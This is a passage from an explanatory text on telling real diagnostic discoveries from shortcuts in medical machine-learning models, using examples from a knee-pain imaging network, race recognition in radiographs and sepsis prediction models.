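A new sign should predict an independent outcome among otherwise similar patients. A shortcut that identifies a hospital or group loses much of its predictive value when the evaluator compares patients within that hospital or group. Within racial and socioeconomic groups, the knee network still predicted pain better than the grades did, and the researchers found no evidence that it relied on a feature specific to one recruitment site. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose network score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe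 pain at follow-up.

A model's success at another hospital is weaker evidence that it relies on signs of disease. Many shortcuts fail at a new hospital, but Gichoya and colleagues' networks recognised patients' race in images from other hospitals. A model could therefore use race as a shortcut wherever doctors under-diagnose the same groups.

It can be hard to tell a discovery from a shortcut, as with the high platelet counts in the Mannheim sepsis model. Schamoni and colleagues cite research suggesting that high platelets before sepsis may worsen the body's inflammatory response. However, their training data suggest another explanation. They trained the model on pairs of snapshots, one from shortly before a sepsis diagnosis and one without sepsis. When both came from the same patient, the snapshot before sepsis was always the later one. Platelet counts often rise in the days after surgery,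 so a high count may partly reflect how long ago the patient had an operation.

Holke and colleagues avoided much of this problem by matching each patient who developed sepsis with ten who had been in the unit equally long. Platelet count was not among their five significant predictors. This weakens the case that the earlier result was a discovery, but it doesn't prove that the result was a shortcut, because the two models differ in other ways. The surprising result for creatinine is also uncertain. The earlier model included blood urea nitrogen and its ratio to creatinine as separate features, so the weight on creatinine alone doesn't show the full effect of a higher creatinine level.

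Once researchers have a candidate sign, they can alter it realistically to confirm that the model uses it, as with planted shortcuts. They can then teach clinicians to recognise the sign and have them look for it in scans from new patients, without telling them the outcomes. If the clinicians' readings improve on predictions made from the established signs alone, the relevance labels should include the new sign.

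The knee research has not reached that stage, because nobody knows which sign to teach. Doctors could still use the network's score, for example to decide whom to consider for a knee replacement. Replacing the radiologists' grades with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. The researchers had no data on whether those additional patients would benefit from surgery, and only a study of treatment could establish that.
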